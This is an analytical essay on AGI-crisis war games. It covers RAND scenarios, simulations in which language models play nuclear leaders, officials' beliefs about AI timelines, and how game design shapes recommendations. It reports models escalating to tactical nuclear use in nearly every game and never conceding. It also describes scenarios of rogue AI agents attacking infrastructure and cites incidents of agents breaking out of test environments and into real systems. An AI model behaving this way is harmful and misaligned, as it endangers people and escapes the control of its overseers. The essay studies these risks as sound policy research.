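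The most serious failure for anyone hoping to simulate a cabinet was that changing the players' identities had no statistically significant effect on the models' choices. Lamparth and colleagues varied the simulated players' professions, ages and genders, and then tried teams made up entirely of "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". A model that picks the same actions for pacifists and sociopaths cannot show how one president would differ from another. These are old models, and the researchers expected better ones to hold more realistic discussions. Anyone using a newer model as a stand-in for officials should first repeat the test with pacifists and sociopaths.

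The study that made headlines, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), took the second approach. It had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

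At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to surrender, but never chose one. At most, a model reduced its level of violence. By comparison, human players used nuclear weapons in two of Pauly's 26 nuclear games.

Part of this contrast comes from the set-up. Payne's leaders were fighting for territory in a contest that one side had to win, and in some scenarios they were warned that the opportunity might not come again. The program also produced random accidents, replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one without telling the opponent. About 86% of the games had at least one. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower step it had chosen. Pauly's game had no mechanism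 that made players' choices more extreme.

Results also depended heavily on which model was playing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. In one scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without getting past nuclear posturing, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne points out that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference. An organiser who replaces human players with models still has to choose which model to use and how to word its instructions, and either choice can change the result.

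Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data only about models, and that treating them as war games is a category error. They suggest that the escalation comes from the training data. The published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than how to accept defeat. Governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. A model playing an AGI crisis would have even less real conduct to learn from. Its training data might include published reports of AGI games, in which case any agreement with human players would partly come from those reports.

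Payne accepts some of this. He argues that simulation is a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. For nuclear crises they have decades of records. For AGI crises the obvious standard is the human games, and a model calibrated to those would reflect their mix of players, with too many AI specialists and nobody from Beijing. Researchers could then simulate RAND's players cheaply and in large numbers, but the results would predict a real cabinet's decisions no better than the human games do.

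The objection is much weaker if models advise the real decision-makers. Payne writes that defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries are already exploring how AI might support human judgement in crises, though he adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. CSIS wants Congress to fund games with AI agents across several agencies and to test draft laws against them. Once officials consult a model during an emergency, its tendencies are part of how that government behaves, so data about the model is evidence about one source of the government's advice.

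Games between models would still be the wrong test of an AI adviser's influence, because that influence depends on whether officials listen to it. Organisers could instead run the same scenario with some groups of officials who have an AI adviser and others who don't, then compare what the groups recommend. The adviser would have to be the model the government uses, with the same instructions. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline suggests that the scenario should include one, since officials in a real emergency will probably be short of time when they ask an AI for advice.

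## What players believe about the speed of AI progress

Two deputy secretaries with near-identical careers can give a president opposite advice if one expects AI to surpass human abilities within a year and the other thinks that is decades away. Some AGI games specify which view is right. In others, players decide for themselves, so their recommendations depend a good deal on what they already believed.

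### Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario leaves players to judge whether the $200 billion Chinese programme described in the intelligence reports can reach AGI within 12 months, and whether the American company in the second turn has crossed the threshold it claims. They have only the company's word for the second claim. They also have some reason to be wary of it, since Axios reported that companies in the Intelligence Rising game tend to stress safety to governments but often give it less priority internally.

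Girven describes the first turn slightly differently, writing that China "announces" its programme. Players might then doubt the programme because they suspect China of boasting, rather than because they think intelligence agencies have misread a secret decision.

Across six runs, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on a few beliefs, including whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. Beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously players took options that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players argued about how China could hurt the United States by reaching AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether such a lead would last.

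Players also disagreed about how much time the government had, depending on what they meant by AGI. Someone who pictures software that can do most office jobs may think there are years to pass laws and negotiate, while someone who pictures a system already designing its successor may think there are only weeks. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in a roundtable, including two members of Congress, broadly agreed that AGI is a disputed concept and that the risks do not depend on a single milestone. If they are right, the company's announcement in Two Moonshots gives players a much clearer moment to decide than a real government would get.

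Players also disagreed about whether China or the technology itself was the greater danger. This divided those who wanted to race from those who would give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

These beliefs may not have caused the advice. A player who has long wanted to confront China may find it easy to believe in a lasting first-mover advantage because it supports that policy. To test whether the belief shapes the advice, researchers would have to give groups different evidence about the advantage and see whether their advice differed.

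Some of the players' requests did not depend much on who was right about the speed of AI progress. Players wanted credible technical checks on AI companies' claims and a framework for working with the companies. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to remove bottlenecks, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Better technical checks would help a government whether it expects AGI next year or thinks the idea is hype. Faster development is more contentious, because a player who fears the technology could think it would make things worse.

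Experts outside the games hold similar combinations of beliefs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes three idealised positions. People who think current methods are nearly sufficient expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s and want urgent investment in safety. Those who think AGI needs new architectures expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and would build up capacity steadily while watching for signs of change. Economic sceptics accept that laboratory progress may be fast but expect businesses to adopt the results slowly, so they see less need to prepare labour policy in advance. Many real experts hold a mixture of these views, but a committee drawn mostly from one camp would probably still play Two Moonshots very differently from one drawn from another.

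### When preventive action pays

A simple rule makes it easier to see where these beliefs enter a decision. Suppose a president is considering whether to stop a rival's AI project by sabotage or force. Let p be the chance that the rival is really close to runaway progress, q the chance that the action would work, L the loss it would avert and C the cost of acting. Acting pays when

p × q × L > C

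which is the same as saying that p must exceed C/(qL). With C = 10, L = 100 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. An official who puts p at 15% should advise against acting, and one who puts it at 25% should advise in favour, even if they agree about everything else.

The threshold is sensitive to the other numbers. This table keeps L at 100.

| Chance that the action works | Threshold for p if C = 5 | If C = 10 | If C = 25 |
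|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 100% | Never pays |
| 25% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 6% | 11% | 28% |

Belief in a lasting first-mover advantage raises L and so lowers the threshold. Fear of the technology can lower L and raise the threshold, because stopping China averts only part of the danger if an American system might also escape human control. If L falls from 100 to 40, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. This may be one reason the players who worried most about safety preferred a deal.

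In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that "mutual assured AI malfunction" would work. Under this proposal, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's progress that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In the rule, the difficulty of hitting the targets makes q low, the unreliable intelligence makes p very uncertain, and the risk of war makes C high. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so L would also be smaller than if one country suddenly pulled ahead. An official who accepts all this would almost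 never recommend an attack.

Small differences in officials' prior beliefs can lead them to respond differently to the same intelligence. Suppose a report of a Chinese breakthrough is four times as likely to arrive if the breakthrough is real as if it is not. An official who thought a breakthrough was 5% likely should raise that estimate to about 17%, and one who started at 10% should raise it to about 31%. If each would act only above 20%, they now disagree about whether to act, although both initially thought a breakthrough unlikely and both read the report correctly.

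The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. With p at 25% and the other numbers as before, acting at once is worth 0.25 × 50 − 10, or 2.5. If the government could first find out for certain whether the rival was close, it would incur the 10 only when it needed to act. If the chance of success stayed at 50%, waiting would then be worth 0.25 × (50 − 10), or 10. Waiting remains the better choice as long as the chance of success after the delay is above 20%. Some players in Two Moonshots asked for a quick way to assess AGI, which could therefore matter more than a better plan of attack. But a player who expects a takeoff within weeks may think it will be too late to stop the rival by the time the assessment arrives.

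### Scenarios that settle the question

In Cyber Surprise, another RAND scenario, the rival has demonstrated its capability, so players do not have to decide whether to believe a claim. RAND reported in March 2026 that players favoured aggressive responses, as the rule would lead one to expect. When p is 100%, acting at a cost of 10 brings an expected benefit of 50. Without the demonstration, a player who privately put p at 5% would expect a benefit of only 2.5 for the same cost, and should recommend holding back.

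The contrast is only suggestive, because the two scenarios differ in more than the strength of the evidence. A cyber capability would alarm a cabinet regardless of what it implied about AGI. A rival can demonstrate a powerful cyber weapon without being close to runaway progress, so players who treat the demonstration as proof of a coming takeoff are relying partly on their own beliefs about AI progress.

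Robot Insurgency leaves players even less to dispute, since they know by its second turn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. They can't dismiss rogue agents as a fantasy, though in a real crisis somebody probably would, perhaps for long enough to affect the outcome.

Suppose four members of a ten-person cabinet think there is a 30% chance that a rival is close to runaway progress, and the other six think the chance is 5%. If each would favour acting only when the chance is above 20%, four would favour it and six would oppose it. If a scenario tells all ten that the danger is real, all ten should favour acting. The scenario has then removed the disagreement that the real decision would depend on, so an observer could easily mistake the unanimity for a sign of what the cabinet would do.

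The unanimous result would still be useful, because it would show what the cabinet would do if someone convinced it of the danger. A forecaster then needs to estimate how likely the cabinet is to be convinced. If 90% of groups act when the scenario states the danger as fact, and a real president has a 15% chance of becoming convinced in time, the chance of action by that route is about 14%. More runs of the same scenario would refine the 90% figure but wouldn't help estimate the chance that a president is convinced.

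Mathematical models of the AGI race depend on similar assumptions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, makes the situation less stable. Unless leaders believe an AGI breakthrough could produce such weapons, those results are not a guide to what their governments would do. A separate RAND model accounts for leaders' beliefs by making the decision to speed up depend on the "perceived" benefits of being first and the perceived risks.

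### What officials believe

The best recent evidence on American officials comes from a survey of 111 national security practitioners that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them had served in the US government or still did, including former under secretaries and retired generals. The median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035.

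Most respondents did not expect a fast takeoff. The median estimate of the gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years, and 20 respondents thought the transition would never happen. An official with those views who heard that China had reached AGI might well think there was time to check whether it was true and negotiate. But someone whose best guess is five years may still see a fair chance of a much faster transition and worry about it.

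Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili nevertheless described respondents at the survey's launch as "very confident" that this would happen. A cabinet with views this varied would probably spend much of a crisis arguing about what was happening. Some respondents said AGI was not a useful concept for policy and accused companies of distorting the definition to attract investment.

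The survey has much the same recruitment problem as RAND's games. The institute found respondents through professional networks and recommendations from them, and 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI important. The survey is therefore probably a better guide to the views of people who play AGI games than to those of a whole cabinet. Respondents thought that the wider national security community underestimated the pace of change. One wrote, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan."

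Other groups give very different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, published in June 2026, reports their forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record, said 2047. The institute polled them between 20 April and 11 May, which overlapped with the start of the survey of security practitioners, so news about AI is unlikely to explain most of the 18-year difference. The questions also differed, and beating top professionals in every such occupation is a demanding test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that their respondents' timelines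 were close to those of professional forecasters, but this is true of only some forecasters.

Brandt and Segal describe a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. The experts disagreed on almost everything except that nobody is prepared to govern the capabilities that could be coming.

There is little direct evidence of what presidents and cabinet secretaries believe about the speed of AI progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. The risk would grow if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They also quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president could say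 this because he expects superintelligence or because he sees AI as the next big export industry, and these beliefs would lead to very different responses to the intelligence report in Two Moonshots.

### Whether Beijing is racing

The first turn of Two Moonshots also has players assume that China's leaders want AGI enough to launch a crash programme. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, argues that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If American officials accept that view, they should be more sceptical of a report about a Chinese moonshot than players who have agreed to treat it as the premise of a game.

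CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. A government would have to find valuable tasks for it and carry them out at a reasonable cost. That effort might fail, which lowers L. If AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, as CNAS thinks it might, p could remain uncertain even afterward.

China's response to an American breakthrough would also depend on how fast its leaders think AI is progressing. In the second turn of Two Moonshots, an American company claims AGI and asks for government help, which would look alarming in Beijing, and China's leaders must decide whether to believe the claim. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, do not expect a sudden strategic defeat, and think the spread of useful applications matters as much as having the best model. Leaders who shared this view would have little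 reason to attack an American laboratory. Mazarr adds that US officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Either belief could change quickly if one country appeared to cross a decisive threshold.

CNAS wants Washington to rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how it would step in. To learn when officials would act, organisers would do better to give players imperfect intelligence than to tell them that China is about to succeed. They could give one group a weak report and another a strong one, and compare how many players in each were ready to act.

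### Old games and new beliefs

Beliefs about AI can change between a game and the publication of its report. Several of the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 said their forecasts had shortened in recent months. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili's explanation that the survey opened just after the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and closed just before news that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. More reports of AI models breaking out of their test environments and acting against real systems followed in July and August, whereas anyone who answered in June was still treating such attacks as largely hypothetical.

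Robot Insurgency is even older. Smith and colleagues set their scenario at a date that has now passed, and players were told to assume the technology of 2025. Officials playing the same script today would remember real incidents, and might find the briefing more believable or notice mistakes in it. The diplomatic background has changed too. Players in 2025 wanted a back channel to Beijing, and in May 2026, according to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

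Older games still have some value after beliefs about AI change, because people who hold a given belief may still recommend the same actions. Officials in 2027 who think AGI confers a lasting lead may favour aggressive action for the same reasons players did in 2025, even if that belief has become much more or less common.

### Asking players before they play

Organisers could record what players believe before the briefing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a good model for questions about dates. They asked respondents for the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each milestone. Two people who both give 2032 as their 50% year may give 2027 and 2030 as their 10% years, and the person who said 2027 has more reason to take a Chinese moonshot seriously. Organisers should also ask about the quantities in the rule, including the chance that a rival's programme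 would succeed within a year and the chance that sabotage would stop it. These questions would take a few minutes of a two-hour game.

With these answers, analysts could adjust an old result for new beliefs. Suppose that 80% of players who put p above the threshold recommended action, compared with 20% of the rest. If 30% of players put p above the threshold, 38% of all players recommended action. If a later survey found that 60% of officials put p above it, analysts would expect 56% of officials to recommend action. Without the recorded beliefs, analysts would have only the 38% figure and could not tell how far out of date it was.

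The adjustment works only if the two groups would still behave as they did before, and they may differ in more than their forecasts. If most of the players with high estimates were defence officials, their jobs could explain their advice better than their forecasts do. Players also decide together, so one persuasive player can influence a decision more than the forecasts of everyone else in the group. Asking about a Chinese breakthrough just before a game could put the idea in players' heads, though organisers could reduce this risk by sending the questions a week or two earlier, mixed with others.

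Many officials may be unable to put numbers on AI risk. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for leadership in AI, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a threshold. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both that question and another about how large the risk was. Of those 56, 61% thought the risk was at least as high as the maximum society should accept.

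That last figure is also a reason not to assume that officials act as soon as a risk crosses their own threshold. Most of those 56 people already considered the danger at or beyond the acceptable limit, but none of them could stop AI development alone, and respondents said the government had no mechanism for acting on a warning sign. Players' questionnaire answers can help explain their recommendations, but a president who shares their beliefs may still have no workable way to act on them.

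## What changes when nothing is at stake

A player in Robot Insurgency can recommend electromagnetic pulse weapons without living through the damage, such as cars that won't start. Nobody dies because of the advice, and no voter hears about it. This may make players reckless, but it could also make them more cautious than a real cabinet, because they don't face the consequences of restraint either.

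### What a game leaves out

In a real attack on power and water systems, officials would have families who depended on both. Fear for them might deter an official from ordering a strike that could bring retaliation, or it might make the official willing to try any drastic measure that seemed likely to end the danger. Players in a war game don't have this fear, and it is hard to say whether its absence makes them more or less likely to take drastic action.

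Players also bear no responsibility for real deaths. An official who must approve an order that will kill people has a reason to hesitate that a player lacks, so games probably overstate how readily governments would use force. They can understate it when inaction also kills. After 26 real deaths in Los Angeles, an official who expected another attack might accept far harsher measures than a player who had read about 26 fictional deaths.

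In a real crisis, a minister may lose their job or the next election for shutting down the banks over a false alarm, or for waiting too long to act. Players in a war game risk only their reputations in the room, which may lead a former deputy secretary to sound measured and a junior analyst to sound decisive.

The effect of fatigue is easier to predict. Harrison and Horne (1999), in *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making*, had ten people play a marketing game, once rested and once during 36 hours without sleep. Late in the sleepless trial, the players could still reason well about written passages, but they kept using failing strategies and struggled to take in changes in the situation. Players of Robot Insurgency have to take in such a change in the second turn, when they learn that AI agents were behind the attack. Rested players absorb the news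 in minutes, but officials who had spent a sleepless week preparing for a conflict with China might take much longer.

Because a game ends, players who order a strike in the last turn never face retaliation, and players who make a concession then never find out whether the other side keeps its word. This could encourage aggression or generosity, depending on what the players are trying to achieve.

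### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND built rival simulations of the Cold War, and both called theirs the Cold War Game. Play turned nuclear several times in the mathematicians' version but never in the social scientists' version.

The mathematicians wanted a game that could eventually test real strategies. Their players jointly managed 19 countries with simple economies, trading five commodities, forming alliances and fighting wars under fixed rules. A table gave the effects of a hydrogen bomb, which in one case destroyed 50% of the target's capital and 30% of both its population and its military forces. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union started by bombing each other, and then a third player, representing a made-up Middle East, occupied them both.

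The social scientists thought this design ridiculous. In their game, teams played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, and wrote their moves in ordinary prose. Referees checked the moves, and a "Committee on Nature" added famines, deaths of leaders and other events outside any government's control. The group ran the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior diplomats joined the last run, which took up nearly all the players' time for a month.

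W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that players developed "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. In a later version at MIT, a student who was a staunch Democrat said that he sympathised with the Republican secretary of state John Foster Dulles for the first time in his life.

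John Emery, who describes both games in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, argues that realism made the difference. The social scientists' players felt the weight of their decisions, which engaged moral intuitions they did not put into words, while the mathematicians' players saw percentages in a table. Emery adds that if self-interest or deterrence were enough to produce restraint, both groups should have shown it.

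That last step is doubtful, because what is in a player's interest depends on the game's rules. A country in the mathematicians' game could lose 30% of its population and keep playing, so a player with no moral feelings would have had less to fear from a nuclear war than in a realistic game.

The two games also differed in many other ways. The mathematicians' players could see one another's boards, while the social scientists' teams submitted secret moves through referees. Not knowing what an opponent is doing can make people careful. The referees could also reject moves that a real government would not have been free to make. Teams playing countries other than the United States had to act as they thought those governments would, which gave the Soviet team a reason to avoid nuclear war whatever its members felt. The American team could choose any strategy, so its restraint is better evidence.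 But in the play that Emery describes, the Soviet team pursued a "peaceful" foreign policy, which gave the Americans little occasion to use nuclear weapons.

The sample is also small. By the formula used earlier for Robot Insurgency, four runs without nuclear use are compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. The first two runs lasted only a few days and served mainly to test the design, and counting only the two longer ones raises the limit to 78%.

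Davison's observation about bold writers who became cautious players is the strongest support for Emery, because it compares the same people as writers and as players. It is still one observer's impression, and Davison was hardly neutral, since he went on to direct such a game at MIT. The emotion seems real. In a survey of participants in MIT's political-military games, 50 of 77 described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". But it remains unproven that emotion caused the restraint.

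### Immersion without restraint

*The Nuclear Biscuit*, a more recent simulation designed by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, produced strong emotions and very little restraint. It uses virtual reality to put people in the position of a US president who has just learned of incoming nuclear missiles. Weiner and Kütt collected data in late 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to the Program on Science and Global Security, the Princeton group that helped create the simulation. Richard Burt, a former chief arms negotiator, said that people came out of it changed.

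According to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from the Hamburg institute IFSH, the player has 15 minutes to respond, and the retaliatory strikes on offer would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Kütt, who works at IFSH, reported in a Guardian article reposted as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* that most participants "picked an escalatory option" and very few chose not to respond. The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on whether a president under attack would decide rationally.

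This does not refute Emery, whose players had weeks to talk and were not under attack, while Weiner and Kütt's had minutes and a short menu of strikes. But it shows that a frightening, realistic simulation does not necessarily make people hold back. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) warns that emotions can distort how people perceive risk and reward, even in decisions about war. If so, a more immersive AGI game might predict a real cabinet's decisions better by reproducing its mistakes, and the players' restraint would be a poor measure of the game's realism.

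### What SIGNAL changed

Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature with an experimental war game, which they run many times while varying that feature. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used this method, with an online game called SIGNAL, to test whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

Three players each run an imaginary country on a map of hexagons and compete for points over five rounds. They score by building infrastructure, controlling resources and losing as little home territory as possible. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, those two had only high-yield weapons, which permanently destroy six hexagons. In another 216, they also had low-yield weapons, which destroy one, and electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable infrastructure. The players came from a Berkeley laboratory's pool of volunteers,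 the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk and a convenience sample.

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, who advised a fictional leader about a rival's new military base, a cyberattack by an unknown party and a nuclear threat. As in the game, some respondents had only high-yield weapons available and others had the full set.

The results come as logistic regression coefficients. A coefficient b for the baseline group converts to a probability of e^b/(1 + e^b), so the game's baseline of 0.981 means that 73% of games with only high-yield weapons went nuclear. Converting the other results in the same way gives these figures:

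| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | All nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: respondent recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey: respondent ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |
| Game: somebody used nuclear weapons | 73% | 73% |
| Game: somebody did so before the final round | 61% | 66% |
| Game: a given nuclear-armed player used them first | 36% | 37% |

The extra weapons nearly doubled nuclear recommendations in the survey but made almost no difference in the game. (The article's text gives a smaller survey coefficient than its table. Using the smaller one would change the 64% to about 60%.) The gap between the two effects is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The game also had room for a larger effect, since about 91% of games would have gone nuclear if the extra weapons had raised the odds as much as they did in the survey.

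Part of the explanation may be that survey respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked without consequences. Those with the full set also had three kinds of nuclear strike to choose from instead of one. The effect weakened when Reddie and Goldblum counted only higher-ranked recommendations, and for first choices it was no longer statistically significant. SIGNAL's players had to spend resources on each action and faced opponents who could retaliate.

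We can't credit the smaller effect in the game to immersion alone. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), who designed SIGNAL, write in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that the game does not offer the immersive experience of a tactical war game. An online session takes about an hour. Moving from the survey to the game added opponents, costs, points and repeated decisions together, and any of these could have shrunk the effect.

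The game did not make people noticeably more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, either. Of the players, 36% were the first to use them, which is close to the survey's 33% and understates players' willingness because only one player in each game can go first. The 73% is higher because it counts games in which either player used them.

The comparison doesn't show how real stakes would change behavior, since neither group had anything to lose but points. The designers added no special penalty for nuclear use because they wanted players to develop their own norms. Letchford and colleagues saw some players provoke others for fun or fire nuclear weapons at random. Real leaders can be erratic too, but few would launch a nuclear attack because they were bored.

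SIGNAL offers a rough measure of the last-turn problem because its players knew which round would be the last. If all the games with only high-yield weapons had run for five rounds, a game that had not yet gone nuclear would have had about a 21% chance of doing so in each of the first four rounds and a 30% chance in the fifth. Conflicts building up over time could explain some of that rise, but it is still a reason to give less weight to what players do just before a game ends.

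### Real money and real mice

Economists have compared real and hypothetical stakes more directly. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury offered people ten choices between a safer gamble, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the larger prize rose with each choice. Someone who cared only about the average payout would pick the safer gamble four times.

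With these small prizes, people picked the safer option 5.2 times on average. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 90, the average was 5.3 if the prizes were imaginary and 7.2 if they were really paid. People seem not to have foreseen how cautious large real prizes would make them. Other economists objected that people always faced the small prizes first, which exaggerated the effect, but Holt and Laury still found it in a later experiment that removed this problem.

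*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that, most often, paying participants did not change their average performance. Payment did tend to make them less generous and less risk-seeking, which Camerer and Hogarth attributed partly to people presenting themselves in a good light when no money is at stake. Players in a war game can do the same by sounding principled or bold.

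People can also be more willing to do harm when the stakes are real than when they are hypothetical. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and that pressing a button would divert it to a single mouse in another cage. Of those who believed the mice were real, 84% pressed the button (no mouse received a shock). Among people who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would press it.

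Holt and Laury's largest prize was $346.50, their participants could win money but not lose it, and each person chose alone. Nobody can extrapolate a trend from those choices to a decision about national survival and millions of lives. The lottery also had a clearly safer option, which an AGI crisis may not. An official who thinks a rival is weeks from runaway progress may think waiting is the riskier choice, while a colleague thinks sabotage is. Real stakes could make both officials more cautious and therefore increase their disagreement.

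### Feeling the weight of rogue AI agents

RAND describes its AGI games as both "immersive" and "time-efficient", but these aims are in tension. Each player spent a month on the social scientists' last Cold War Game, enough time for about 80 two-hour exercises.

Robot Insurgency resembles Reddie and Goldblum's survey more than it resembles SIGNAL, because its players advise a leader, may back several measures at once and face no opponent who can respond. If the survey's findings apply to the game, listing a drastic option could produce more support for it than players would give if they had to bear its consequences. RAND could check this by asking players to rank their recommendations and name the one they would keep if the president accepted only one.

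The players' imagination is another limit. RAND's players in the 1950s could draw on memories of the Second World War and Hiroshima, but nobody in Robot Insurgency had seen AI agents take over a factory. Officials can now draw on the incidents of 2026, but those were much smaller. Players who can't picture a threat may treat it as a puzzle, or base their feelings about it on films.

Viral Uplift is a useful comparison for Robot Insurgency because its players had all lived through a pandemic. RAND could ask players of both scenarios the question about emotional involvement that MIT's players answered. If Viral Uplift's players reported much more involvement, that would suggest that Robot Insurgency's players were not feeling much of what real officials would feel, though the scenarios differ in other ways too.

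Longer games could introduce some fatigue and, if players' choices affect what happens next, make them live with those choices. But Proud Prophet, which ran around the clock for twelve days, showed that longer games don't guarantee restraint, and few cabinet-level officials would agree to play for that long.

Having people play their own jobs may partly make up for the missing stakes, because someone who has closed an airport or briefed a president about casualties can remember how it felt. Smith and colleagues managed this for some players in two of their runs. The effect may be weaker when the role-play is light. Green found that well-suited roles made little difference in a steel dispute, but that finding is a weak guide here because the dispute put no lives at risk.

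Organisers can make players answer for their advice, even though they can't make them responsible for real deaths. They could tell a random half of the groups that each player must defend the group's recommendation afterwards before a panel of former cabinet secretaries. If those groups recommended fewer strikes or shutdowns than the others, the organisers would know that even modest accountability changes what players recommend. They could also ask players to vote privately before the discussion, to see whether they were already that cautious or became so in front of their colleagues.

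## How designers and facilitators shape the result

The players in Robot Insurgency most wanted to know who had attacked, and they worried about what attacks might come next. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND had raised both subjects in turn 1, when it asked players how they would respond without knowing who was responsible and what they would do to prevent future attacks. The results therefore can't show whether these players would have raised either subject unprompted, or how long they would have spent on it, though a sensible cabinet would probably have raised both.

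Organisers can affect a result at every stage, from picking the crisis to writing the report. Some of their choices only focus the discussion, while others nearly decide how it ends.

### RAND's choices

A designer settles facts that a real cabinet would dispute, and also decides which crisis to stage. RAND chose to "lean into" the loss of control over AI because people often describe the possible harm as very large, which is a fair reason to rehearse for it, although Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how such a risk might appear. The project's funders include Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on catastrophic AI risks. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, but their interests probably affect which kinds of game anyone can afford to run.

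RAND writes the courses of action that the players' fictional staffs present. Real cabinets also work from options prepared by their staffs, and a real National Security Advisor also steers the meeting, but another staff might have written a different list. In the survey by Reddie and Goldblum, offering more types of nuclear weapon nearly doubled the share of people who recommended using one. RAND could test how much its own list matters by having two teams of former officials write options separately from the same briefing, then running the game with each list.

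Turn 2 usually makes the crisis worse, though sometimes it only sends it in an unexpected direction. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues used it to remove the leverage the government had in turn 1. Outside these games, alarms often turn out to be false, and a government that shut down half the country over a faulty software update would regret it. Players rarely have to regret overreacting. When the facilitator asks them at the end to review their first recommendations, they already know that things got worse, so they are likely to wish they had done more. If the attack failed in some randomly chosen runs, organisers could see how much of that wish comes from the script.

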